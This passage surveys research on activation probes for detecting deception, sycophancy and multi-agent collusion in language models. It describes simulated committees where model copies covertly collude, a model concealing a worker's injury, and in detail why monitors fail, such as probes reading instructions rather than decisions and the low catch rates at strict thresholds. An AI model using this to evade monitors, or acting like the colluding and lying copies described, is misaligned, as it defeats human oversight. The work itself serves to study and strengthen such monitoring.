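Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to avoid this dependence on particular lies by building the detector from roles. A probe trained on one dataset can use any pattern that happens to separate its lies from its honest answers, such as a topic or a style. If deceptive characters have something in common internally, a direction that separates them from honest characters might carry over better. The method has four steps:

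1. The researchers wrote prompts for eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. Every role answered the same ten questions, which asked, for example, what to include in a project handover when past problems reflect badly on you.
2. They averaged the activations at layer 14 over the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies from a role. This gave one vector per role.
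3. They subtracted the average honest vector from the average deceptive one to get a contrast direction, d. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the role vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. This analysis doesn't use the labels "honest" and "deceptive".
4. To score a new reply, they averaged its activations into a vector z and computed d·z, or measured z along the first component. Neither score requires any training on lies. Alternatively, they measured z along the first three components and trained an ordinary probe on those three numbers.

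The contrast direction is a difference of means that treats each whole role, rather than each reply, as one example. The components in the last step limit what a trained probe can learn, because the probe receives three numbers that describe how the roles differ, instead of thousands of activation entries.

The first component separated the deceptive roles cleanly from the honest ones, with the default assistant near the honest end. Mahadik and Skapars then tried the method on five deception datasets, three of them from Liars' Bench, and five sycophancy datasets. For sycophancy, they used a second set of roles, five sycophantic and five blunt or critical. The contrast direction and the first component both detected the behaviour to some extent on datasets that were not used to derive them. Probes trained on three components beat probes trained on the full activations for most combinations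 of training and test dataset. They sometimes did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset, as one would expect if full-activation probes rely partly on patterns specific to one dataset.

The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Probes carried over well within each group but poorly between them. The role components narrowed this gap. A copy can flatter by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct criticism or accepting the user's framing of a problem, and a probe trained on one form may miss another. The deception datasets did not form clear groups. When the researchers combined the deceptive and sycophantic roles, probes also carried over better between the two behaviours.

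These results come from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each test set had only 22 to 201 examples. Mahadik and Skapars explored several families of deceptive role before settling on these eight, so the choice may partly suit the datasets they used. They did not test the harm-pressure knowledge report.

### The method on larger models

Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the role direction on Llama-3.3-70B and three other models, using more prompts and questions. They kept only the replies that a language model judged to be clearly in character. On Llama, at the layer that Liars' Bench uses, the direction built with the published roles had AUROCs above 0.93 on the three datasets where the prompt encourages lying. On the knowledge report its AUROC was 0.148, so honest answers mostly scored as more deceptive than lies.

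A plausible explanation for the reversal is that 125 of the 139 lies in the knowledge report are denials of knowledge, while the published deceptive roles lie by controlling what they disclose. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten roles. Four of them, including a feigned novice and an amnesiac witness, deny knowledge they have. The other six are honest. Three admit they don't know the answer, and three know it and give it.

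To measure transfer, they trained a probe on one dataset, tested it on each of the others, and averaged the AUROCs over all the combinations. The table compares these single-dataset probes with the two role directions at each model's middle layer:

| Model | Probe trained on one dataset | Published roles | Extended roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.746 | 0.700 | 0.921 |
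| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.716 | 0.633 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.559 | 0.451 | 0.453 |

The extended roles beat the single-dataset probes on three of the four models, but the published roles beat them only on Llama. The published roles did poorly on Mistral partly because of how transfer is measured. If a direction ranks the training dataset slightly backwards, the measurement flips its sign for every test dataset. This happened on Mistral, where the published roles scored 0.456 on the harm-pressure choice set.

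Training an ordinary probe on more kinds of lie removed much of the extended roles' advantage. On Llama, a probe trained on all the datasets except the one under test averaged 0.850. Without the knowledge report, it scored 0.915, nearly matching the extended roles' 0.917.

The choice of layer also mattered. The extended roles beat the single-dataset probe at all 16 depths tested on Llama, but at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen. On Gemma, their score was 0.921 at the middle layer but 0.425 three layers earlier. An engineer would need labelled lies from the model being monitored to find out which layers work, but the method's appeal is that it doesn't need them.

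The researchers first suspected that the extended roles scored poorly on Qwen because the model didn't play them well. Qwen stayed fully in character in only 28% of its replies, compared with 69% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. Moving the role prompt into the user's message and telling Qwen to stay in character raised its share to 69%, but the extended roles still scored only 0.469, below the single-dataset probe. Most of the shortfall came from the knowledge report, and the researchers don't know why the roles fail there.

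It is also unclear how much the choice of roles mattered. Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from the set published with the Assistant Axis, an earlier study of how characters differ inside a model, and divided them arbitrarily into "deceptive" and "honest" groups. The designed roles transferred better than 97.5% of these arbitrary divisions, which reached at most 0.828. But when the researchers added ten more random roles to the random groups, the addition helped as much as the ten designed roles had in about one case in six. The deceptive roles therefore capture something relevant to lying, but the data don't show that roles about denying knowledge were the right ones to add.

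### Lies and honest denials in the same words

With the ten added roles, the AUROC on Llama's knowledge report rose to 0.912 at the middle layer. This may not mean the probe got better at detecting lies, because a detector could do just as well without activations, by checking whether the reply denies knowledge. About 90% of the lies are denials, compared with under 7% of the honest answers (135 of 2,000). In a random pair of one lie and one honest answer, there is about an 84% chance that only the lie is a denial. In another 15% or so of pairs, both replies are denials or neither is, and these ties count as half. This detector's AUROC would therefore be about 0.84 + 0.08, or 0.92.

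The direction built from the ten new roles alone appears to work roughly this way. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, it flagged 88% of the lies in the knowledge report. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest denials. A detector that relies on the reply's wording can't distinguish them, but one that registers whether the model knows the answer could. The published roles scored 0.715, the ten new roles 0.712 and the extended roles 0.721.

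An AUROC of 0.72 is within the range that random directions produced on the same replies. The researchers drew 1,000 random directions in activation space, computed the AUROC of each, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The upper end of that range was 0.733, and all three role directions fell inside it.

Random directions can score this high because the two groups of replies differ in more than honesty. If scores were unrelated to the labels, sampling noise with 78 lies and 112 honest denials would keep 95% of AUROCs between about 0.42 and 0.58. The band for random directions is much wider, so many of them pick up differences between the two groups' activations. One likely cause of these differences is that the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

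On the whole knowledge report, where wording also differs, the random band at Llama's middle layer reached 0.926, so a random direction could match even the score of 0.912. A random direction is equally likely to point either way, so the band should extend about as far below 0.5 as above it. The reversal at 0.148 would then fit inside it too, although that result came from an earlier layer, where the band may be narrower. Comparing the scores only with 0.5 would have made both results look meaningful.

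The role directions did no better than random on Qwen's identical replies. On Gemma, the extended roles scored at the edge of the random band, but there were only 34 lies. On Mistral, the published roles scored 0.784, above the random band's upper limit of 0.755. So the finding that role directions mainly detect wording holds for some models but not all.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction meant to detect whether the model knows the answer. They used 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 that nobody could answer, wrote the same denial after each, and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the known ones. On the identical replies, this direction scored above the random band on Llama (0.793) and Mistral (0.840), barely above it on Qwen, and inside it on Gemma. But it was not clearly better on Llama than an ordinary instruction-pair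 probe at the same layer, which scored 0.779. The questions behind the lies also differ from those behind the honest denials, so even the scores above the band don't prove that the direction detects knowledge.

### Sycophancy and lying

On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues used the same five sycophantic and five critical roles as Mahadik and Skapars. With the knowledge report left out, the direction from these roles transferred between the lie datasets better than the direction from the extended deception roles (0.936 against 0.917), although none of the sycophantic or critical roles is deceptive. On the knowledge report, the sycophancy direction was strongly reversed, at 0.167.

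Flattery and lying may share a representation in the model, or both directions may measure something more superficial, such as how readily a reply goes along with the prompt. The second possibility would explain why the sycophancy direction did well when a prompt encouraged lying and badly on the knowledge report, where the prompt didn't encourage it. Steering experiments also suggest that the extended deception direction partly captures style. When the researchers pushed Llama's activations along it, the model revealed an unfavourable fact less often, and its answers took on the style of the deceptive roles.

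*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that a shared direction may miss kinds of lie that were not in its training set. On the same 70B model, probes trained on five kinds of true and false statement carried over well to one another but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model says something false to agree with the user. Probes trained on sycophantic lies failed on the other five kinds. Training on all six kinds together gave high scores on every kind, so one direction can cover them all if the training set includes them. The two types of probe were more alike in the base model, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, so chat training may have made sycophantic lies harder for a general probe to detect.

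### More varied training data

If a probe detects only the kinds of lie it was trained on, the obvious remedy is to train it on more kinds. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces a training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including deception games and prompts that pressure the model to lie to the user. Most of the data is artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include the model's reasoning, so there are few examples of how a reasoning model lies.

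More varied training data doesn't always improve a probe. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied instruction pairs for their 31 models, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Al Zami and colleagues expanded their role-play from 30 questions to 150, with different topics, formats and ways of deceiving. On Llama, the direction built from all 150 averaged 0.881 over the five lie datasets, below the 0.911 from the best single family of ten questions. Much of the loss on the knowledge report came from questions to which an honest character truthfully answers "I don't know". These results fit the experiments with the 15 false-belief roles, where the probes that held up best were trained on data that separated truth from whatever usually accompanies it.

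### How many lies a monitor would catch

All these AUROCs look less useful once the monitor has to keep false alarms low. Al Zami and colleagues set a threshold for each dataset that flagged 1% of its own honest answers, and averaged the share of lies caught over each model's datasets:

| Model | Instruction-pair probe | Published roles | Extended roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32% | 34% | 47% |
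| Gemma-3-27B | 28% | 8% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 13% | 13% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The researchers tested six detectors in this way, and none caught half the lies on any model. The 47% was the best result.

An operator would probably do worse, because choosing these thresholds requires honest answers from each new setting. With one fixed threshold, set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, the extended roles caught 41% of the lies on Llama and flagged 3% of the honest answers. The knowledge direction caught 34% of the lies but flagged 23% of the honest answers, and that many false alarms would be unworkable with hundreds of copies.

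The average also includes complete failures. At Llama's middle layer, the instruction-pair probe ranked the lies in the knowledge report well (AUROC 0.936), but at the fixed threshold it caught none of the 139. An operator who checked only the ranking would have monitored every copy with a probe that missed every lie of this kind.

Role directions had no general advantage over an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs. On lies that Llama told under new system prompts, the extended roles scored 0.977 and the instruction-pair probe 0.971. Al Zami and colleagues also tested both on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, most of them from models fine-tuned to lie. On these, the extended roles averaged 0.705 and the instruction-pair probe 0.784.

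## Does the probe read a copy's instructions or its decision?

Deception probes do best when a prompt encourages the lie, possibly because they detect the encouragement. If deceptive and honest replies come from copies with different prompts, a probe can separate them by detecting the prompt instead of what the copy chose to do. This is a particular problem for copies with assigned roles, because their prompts differ by design. A probe that responds to prompts will score some roles higher than others, regardless of how the copies behave.

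The instruction-pair probe has this problem because its labels record whether the honest or the dishonest prompt came before a statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains that engineers drop the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe reads activations from unfinished text such as "The blue whale is the..." and can't use the truth of the finished sentence. This is meant to make the probe learn the model's intent, but the probe is still trained to predict which prompt came first.

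A small calculation shows why training would favour the prompt. Suppose an instruction to collude moves a copy's activations by 10 units in one direction, and the decision to act on it moves them by 1 unit in another direction, at right angles to the first. In the training data, every colluder has both and every honest copy has neither. To score colluders 2 points higher, the probe needs weights a and c for the two directions such that

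10a + c = 2

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The usual penalty on large weights favours the pair with the smallest a² + c², which is about a = 0.198 and c = 0.020. The instruction then contributes 1.98 of the 2 points. A copy that receives the instruction and refuses it scores 1.98, almost the same as a colluder, and nothing in the training data would reveal the mistake.

### Committees with refusers

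Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added such refusers to a test of collusion probes. They simulated committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model. Each committee chose between a fair option, which the evidence supported, and a target option, which colluders tried to push through. The 50 scenarios came from Rose and colleagues' collusion benchmark and ranged from medical ethics to research funding. The copies discussed the case in public for four rounds and then voted.

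All the copies on a committee started with the same system prompt. In the first, second or third round, some also received a private brief with a motive for collusion and an instruction to steer the committee without being noticed. If two or more copies had the brief, they could exchange private messages before each public round. In one episode, a committee had to decide whether to fix security holes in a state's voting software. Two members learned from their brief that the governor's office wanted the matter kept quiet. They agreed in private on how to play down the risk. One then sent the committee a message that reads like an independent opinion, saying that trusting the vendor was "both technically and operationally prudent".

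The main groups differed in what the selected members received:

| Group | What the selected members received | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | The collusion brief and a private channel | 1,000 |
| Refusers | The same brief and channel, plus a note that they have decided not to go along | 300 |
| Free choosers | The same brief and channel, plus a sentence leaving the decision to them | 900 |
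| Honest coordinators | A brief with an honest motive, and a private channel | 600 |
| Ordinary committees | Nothing extra | 700 |

In two smaller groups, copies openly stated a preference for the target, or the chair publicly urged the committee towards it to save money. The researchers wrote each brief in five wordings and always tested a probe on scenarios and wordings left out of its training data.

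They also scored each episode before the vote. In successful collusion, the colluders by definition voted for the target, so a monitor with access to the vote can detect it from the vote alone. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion without using activations. Two language models that judged the public conversation scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

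### What each comparison can show

Mohsin and Rahman set out a rule for interpreting these tests. A probe's success can be credited to one variable only if the two groups differ in that variable and in nothing else, apart from what the copies write as a result. The main comparisons differ as follows:

| Comparison | What differs between the groups | What a high AUROC could reflect |
|---|---|---|
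| Colluders and honest copies | Instruction, goal and decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal and decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers, with the brief and private messages deleted | Only their public messages | What the copies wrote |
| Colluders that acted on the brief and colluders that didn't | Decision | The decision |
| Free choosers that joined and free choosers that stayed out | Decision | The decision |

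Earlier tests of collusion probes used the comparison in the top row. Every colluding copy had been instructed to collude and no honest copy had, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting either the instruction or the decision to collude.

None of the other comparisons isolates the decision completely. A refuser doesn't really make a choice, because its prompt states that it has already decided. When copies with the same prompt behave differently, the researchers infer the decision from behaviour instead of assigning it at random. Mohsin and Rahman therefore draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree.

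### Colluders and refusers look alike

The probes in this study use the activation at the last token of each public message, averaged over three middle layers. Mohsin and Rahman followed the published recipe of Rose and colleagues, training a probe on colluders and honest members of the same committees. Its AUROC was 0.46 for separating colluders from refusers, slightly worse than guessing, and only 0.60 for separating colluders from honest coordinators. Before the vote, it caught 6% of collusion attempts with a 1% false alarm rate.

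AcMAS, a different kind of detector also published in 2026, failed in the same way. It flags copies whose activations drift away from those of normal copies. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of copies on ordinary committees. An operator could use its flags to find copies that had received unusual instructions, but couldn't reliably tell which of them were colluding.

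The obvious fix is to include refusers in the probe's training data. Mohsin and Rahman trained a second probe with refusers, honest coordinators and the other harmless groups as negative examples. They called it the hard-negative probe because these cases are hard to tell from collusion. It appeared to solve the problem, separating colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 and catching 86% of collusion attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate.

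But only a refuser's context contains a refusal note, so the new probe could succeed by checking for a brief without that note. To test this, the researchers deleted the brief and the private messages, reran the model on the same public messages, and scored the new activations. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

They repeated the test in three other settings, after committing in advance to count a result as a replication only if the AUROC was at least 0.90 with the brief and at most 0.75 without it:

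| Setting | With the brief | Without the brief | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, code review | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B, committees | 0.999 | 0.774 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, committees | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.75–0.85 |

In the code-review task, a board decides whether to approve a software change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. Only this setting met the rule, and it did so narrowly. The two other models count as partial replications. The cut-off exaggerates the difference, since all three intervals include 0.75. The probe lost much of its accuracy in every setting, but less than in the original test.

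The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text in its context. If a copy had decided to collude but its public messages gave no hint of this, deleting the brief would also delete every trace of the decision, so even a perfect decision detector would do no better than chance. Mohsin and Rahman also note that the shortened contexts are unlike anything in the probe's training data.

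Colluders that did nothing are better evidence, because their context stays intact. In about 15% of the collusion episodes, the copies with the brief made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the hard-negative probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of the episodes where colluders acted and 5% of those with refusers. The AUROC would also have been at most about 0.92, rather than 1.00, if the inactive colluders had scored like the refusers, which behaved the same way.

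The free choosers all had the same prompt, yet the hard-negative probe ranked those that joined above those that stayed out with an AUROC of 0.86. Copies that stayed out averaged 2.17 standard deviations above the average message from the harmless groups, and copies that joined averaged 4.92. The prompt alone accounts for 2.17 of these standard deviations and joining adds another 2.75, so the averages don't support Mohsin and Rahman's conclusion that most of the score follows the prompt. The probe responds to both the prompt and the decision, and an innocent copy with the prompt still scores high enough to risk a false alarm. If harmless messages followed a normal distribution, only about 1.5% of them would score above 2.17.

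### How much a monitor could do without activations

Some of the signal that probes detect is also available from outside the model. Mohsin and Rahman fitted a logistic regression to the length of a copy's messages, its position in the speaking order, the number of messages it sent and the size of the committee. The regression separated colluders from copies on ordinary committees with an AUROC of 0.883, but colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542. A score of 0.9 on colluders and ordinary copies therefore shows very little about a probe, because a regression that ignores what the messages say does almost as well.

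The hard-negative probe detected the brief more reliably than simple text matching did. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 86% of attempts, while a classifier that counted words and word pairs in the system prompts and private messages caught 49%. The probe detected the brief even in an unfamiliar wording. This advantage matters only to an overseer who can't see the prompts, since one who can see them could read the instruction directly.

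Access to the brief also explains most of the probe's lead over monitors that read the public conversation. The best of these, a Mistral model acting as judge, caught 25% of attempts. To estimate how much any reader of the public record could find, Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option each message argued for and trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. It caught 5%. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The classifier caught none of these, while the probe caught 77%. The Mistral judge did better than the classifier by using cues other than members' positions, so 5% isn't a strict ceiling, but the comparison shows that the text monitors had little evidence to use. Most of the attempts that weren't visible in public also failed.

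### Training a probe on choices

All the free choosers had the same brief, so a probe trained on them can't rely on it to tell them apart. Mohsin and Rahman used 674 copies that agreed in private and voted for the target, and 560 that refused. On scenarios held out of training, this decision probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, although its training data contained no refusal notes.

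With the brief and private messages deleted, the AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the hard-negative probe. By the argument above, this score can come only from the public messages, so it shows that colluding copies write somewhat differently from those that refuse. The researchers instead take it as evidence that the activations encode the decision. The result also depends on the labels. When the researchers counted a copy as having joined by its vote alone, the AUROC without the brief was 0.62, about the same as the hard-negative probe's.

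The 0.98 needs similar caution. When a free chooser writes in public, its context includes its private messages, which usually state whether it is taking part. The labels also came from those messages. The probe may therefore detect a "yes" or "no" written a moment earlier, which is less useful than detecting an unspoken decision. Its worst false alarms fit this explanation, because they came from honest coordinators, which also agree with their partners in private. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe encodes private agreement more than covert intent.

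The decision probe was a much weaker alarm than its AUROC suggests. It caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding harmless groups without a collusion brief to the negative examples raised this to 30%, and adding copies that could choose whether to coordinate honestly raised it to 45%. That 45% fell to 24% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The researchers tried these additions after seeing earlier results, so the 45% is exploratory.

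Adding more examples of joining made little difference to recall. With the same strict labels, increasing the number of joiners from 160 to 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%. With looser labels and some of the extra negatives, increasing it from 214 to 1,802 lowered recall from 32% to 30%. Collecting more kinds of harmless behaviour is therefore a better first step towards improving the decision probe than collecting more collusion, although a larger model might also carry a clearer signal.

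### What the collusion probes may be detecting

Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probes mostly detect whether a copy holds a collusive goal that it has not refused, which falls between reading its instructions and reading its decision. This would explain why inactive colluders still score high and refusers don't. It also fits a further test, in which the probes responded to copies that had been trained to collude but given no brief.

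An intervention gives this interpretation some support. When the researchers removed the hard-negative probe's direction from colluders' activations as they wrote, successful collusion fell from 41% of episodes to 26%. Removing a random direction instead gave a rate of 43%. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. So the direction plays some part in collusion but isn't enough to cause it.

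The probe may respond differently to collusion that arises without any instruction. On published episodes in which copies began to collude openly without being told to, the probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-count classifier scored 0.89. Rose and colleagues also found only partial transfer from instructed to uninstructed collusion. In one of their test environments, the copies put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so text monitors would have had little evidence to use.

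### The same confound in single models

Researchers have found the same problem in deception probes for single copies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions and system prompts that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. When told to answer falsely, the models gave the correct answer anyway in 29–41% of cases. A probe that detected lies should have scored these cases like honest answers. But on the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the model lied and 0.998 when it didn't. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, not whether the deception succeeds.

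The study also shows that a harmless role can disturb such a probe. When the prompt asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. Kumar's second experiment used a different layer, where the probe averaged 0.921 without any change to its training data. After Kumar added examples in four of the styles to that data, the new probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the change of layer. Kumar accepts that the improved probe may just be better at recognising deceptive prompts in any style.

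Testing on new topics doesn't expose this shortcut if the prompt templates stay the same. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on each of the other two. The AUROC was 1.0 for all six combinations. But every lie followed a role-play prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the prompt template.

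In a later test, Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, or the reverse, and also transferred probes between model families. To compare models with different activations, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to those from 48 shared prompts. The average AUROC was 0.821, so the probes had learned something beyond one template. But both games called for lying, so the probes could still have been detecting the instruction to deceive. Prompt length may also have contributed. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones, the score for one transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero. However, the padding itself disturbed Phi-3's activations, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

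A probe can also track the answer a prompt prescribes instead of the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model answered by giving one of two letters. Probes trained only where the prescribed letter was also the true answer had AUROCs near zero in deceptive contexts, where the two differ. Training on honest and deceptive contexts together, with the meaning of the letters randomised, raised the AUROC to 1.000. The activations still carried the truth in deceptive contexts, so a near-zero AUROC doesn't show that the information is missing.

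### Deception without an instruction

The alternative is to study models that choose to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety log and knows that a faulty guard has injured a worker. If it reports the injury, regulators will stop work at the factory and impose heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Another language model judged whether each reply was honest.

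A probe trained on the reply tokens separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC of 0.981. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reply, reached only 0.604. Honest and deceptive replies came from the same kind of prompt but not identical prompts, so differences between scenarios could have raised the first probe's score. The low score before the reply suggests that they didn't raise it much. It also suggests that an overseer can't expect to identify a copy that is about to lie from its processing of the prompt alone.

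Probes trained on deception the model chose for itself transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse. Luikham's probe for chosen deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on chosen deception. The gap was larger when the probe also had to name the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions that the model had chosen for itself. Luikham suggests that chosen deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns them can also find the more obvious ones. Alternatively, the judge's imperfect labels may have made the probe less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

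*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It measured how often the detector scored a deceptive response higher than a truthful response to the same example. The detector did so 90–100% of the time when a prompt had asked for deception. When the model had deceived without such a prompt, it did so 54–61% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 53–72% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The models, scenarios and training data all differ from Luikham's, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap between the two sets of results.

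### When detecting an instruction is useful

Mohsin and Rahman argue that a probe that detects instructions is still useful when the overseer can't see the instructions, for example because an attacker has taken over a copy or hidden a command in a document it reads. Kumar makes a similar case for using a deception probe as an "intent monitor", which would detect that a copy has deceptive instructions even when its answers happen to be correct.

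This argument partly applies to role-assigned copies. The operator already knows the role prompts, but copies also read text from tools, users and one another. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents recruited others through messages. A probe that responds when a copy receives a secret plan could alert the operator before the copy acts. In the simulated committees, the alarm usually went off in the round when the brief arrived.

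However, such a probe will also respond to legitimate roles that resemble a secret plan, such as playing an attacker in a security exercise or negotiating without revealing a company's limits. The hard-negative probe learned to ignore honest coordinators because its training data included them, and an operator would have to add examples of every unusual role in use. An alarm also wouldn't show whether a copy had accepted the plan or refused it, so punishing or shutting down every flagged copy would harm copies that had behaved well.

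### A checklist for collusion monitors

Mohsin and Rahman turned their controls into a checklist that applies to monitors of text as well as activations:

| Control | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Score before the outcome, and include failed attempts | Detecting the votes |
| Include copies that receive the instruction and refuse it | Detecting that an instruction arrived |
| Delete the instruction and score again | Detecting the brief or the refusal note |
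| Compare copies that decide differently under the same prompt | Detecting the prompt instead of the choice |
| Try a baseline that doesn't use the model | Detecting message length or speaking order |
| Build the best possible reader of the public record | Reading too much into a lead over text monitors |
| Test a goal that no prompt mentions | Detecting only instructions |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with enough harmless cases | Overlooking a useless alarm behind a high AUROC |
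| Set thresholds on new wordings and new tasks | Promising a false-alarm rate that won't hold |

The same-prompt control is the most informative for a fleet of copies, and *Telling FIBS* shows how to run it. The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer and sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times. This produced both honest and deceptive answers to the same question under the same hint, for 197 to 601 questions per model. An operator could likewise sample one role prompt repeatedly and check whether the probe separates the copies that misbehave from those that don't.

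Setting a strict threshold requires many harmless episodes. With Mohsin and Rahman's 1,900 harmless episodes, a 1% false-alarm rate means 19 false alarms. One part of the benchmark by Rose and colleagues had at most 36 harmless episodes, so even one false alarm would exceed 1%. A stricter threshold can also catch far fewer cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by tool-using agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 19% at one that flagged 1%.

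Passing one of these controls doesn't mean a probe will pass the others, or controls not listed here. In the experiments with false-belief roles, a probe of Cundy and Gleave's design still distinguished true answers from false ones when both followed the same role prompt. von Klinski and colleagues also tested it on prompts where the honest answer broke a formatting rule. For example, a prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Its AUROC was 0.032, which means it almost always rated the correctly formatted wrong answer as more honest.

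## Does the probe still work on copies trained for their roles?

An operator can also give a copy its role by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, such as conversations in which the model plays the character. Fine-tuning often changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared ones, so the operator can keep one large model and a separate adapter for each role.

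Unlike a role prompt, fine-tuning changes the weights, and so changes how the model turns text into activations. The direction a probe uses to separate honest from deceptive replies in the original model may separate them less well in the fine-tuned copy, or separate something else. A probe could therefore work under every role prompt and still fail on a copy trained for its role.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

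Sturgeon, Africa and Black compared prompted and fine-tuned characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. Their 15 historical characters were ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler. Historians know roughly what such people believed and which of their beliefs were wrong. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. A probe that tracks only truth should score the two sets alike, since both are false.

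The researchers changed the model's character in five ways:

- **System prompt:** a description of the character's identity, era and way of speaking.
- **Examples in the context:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name.
- **Ordinary character fine-tuning:** training on 300 answers written in character.
- **Deeper character training:** a method called Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.
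- **Emergent misalignment:** training on narrow harmful data, in this case bad medical advice, after which the model misbehaves much more broadly. This doesn't produce a historical character, so the researchers tested it on other false claims, such as denials of atrocities.

They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They used a probe from the original model for the prompted copies, but trained a new probe for each fine-tuned copy on that copy's activations.

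Prompting had little effect on the truth scores, even though Llama claimed to be the character in every test. The character's false beliefs still scored as false, though slightly higher relative to the other false statements. The difference was about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model.

Fine-tuning had a wider range of effects. The table gives the results for Llama, including two tests of behaviour. In the first, the researchers inserted a false claim as the copy's own earlier reply and then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

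| Training | Rise in truth score | Copy defends the claim | Copy reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When challenged, the copy with ordinary fine-tuning often dropped the claim but stayed in character. Playing Darwin, for example, it admitted that the aether was outside his competence. The emergently misaligned copy often just repeated itself. It also defended false claims about ordinary facts at high rates, so part of its behaviour is a general tendency to stick to its claims.

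The three rises in truth score aren't strictly comparable. The 0.05 is the direct rise in the scores of the character's false beliefs. The 0.124, measured at layer 30, is how much more those scores rose than the scores of false statements the character would have rejected. At layer 56, that difference is 0.201. The later layer is probably more reliable, because the researchers found that a truth probe trained on plain text fell to chance at layers 24–30 on text in chat format.

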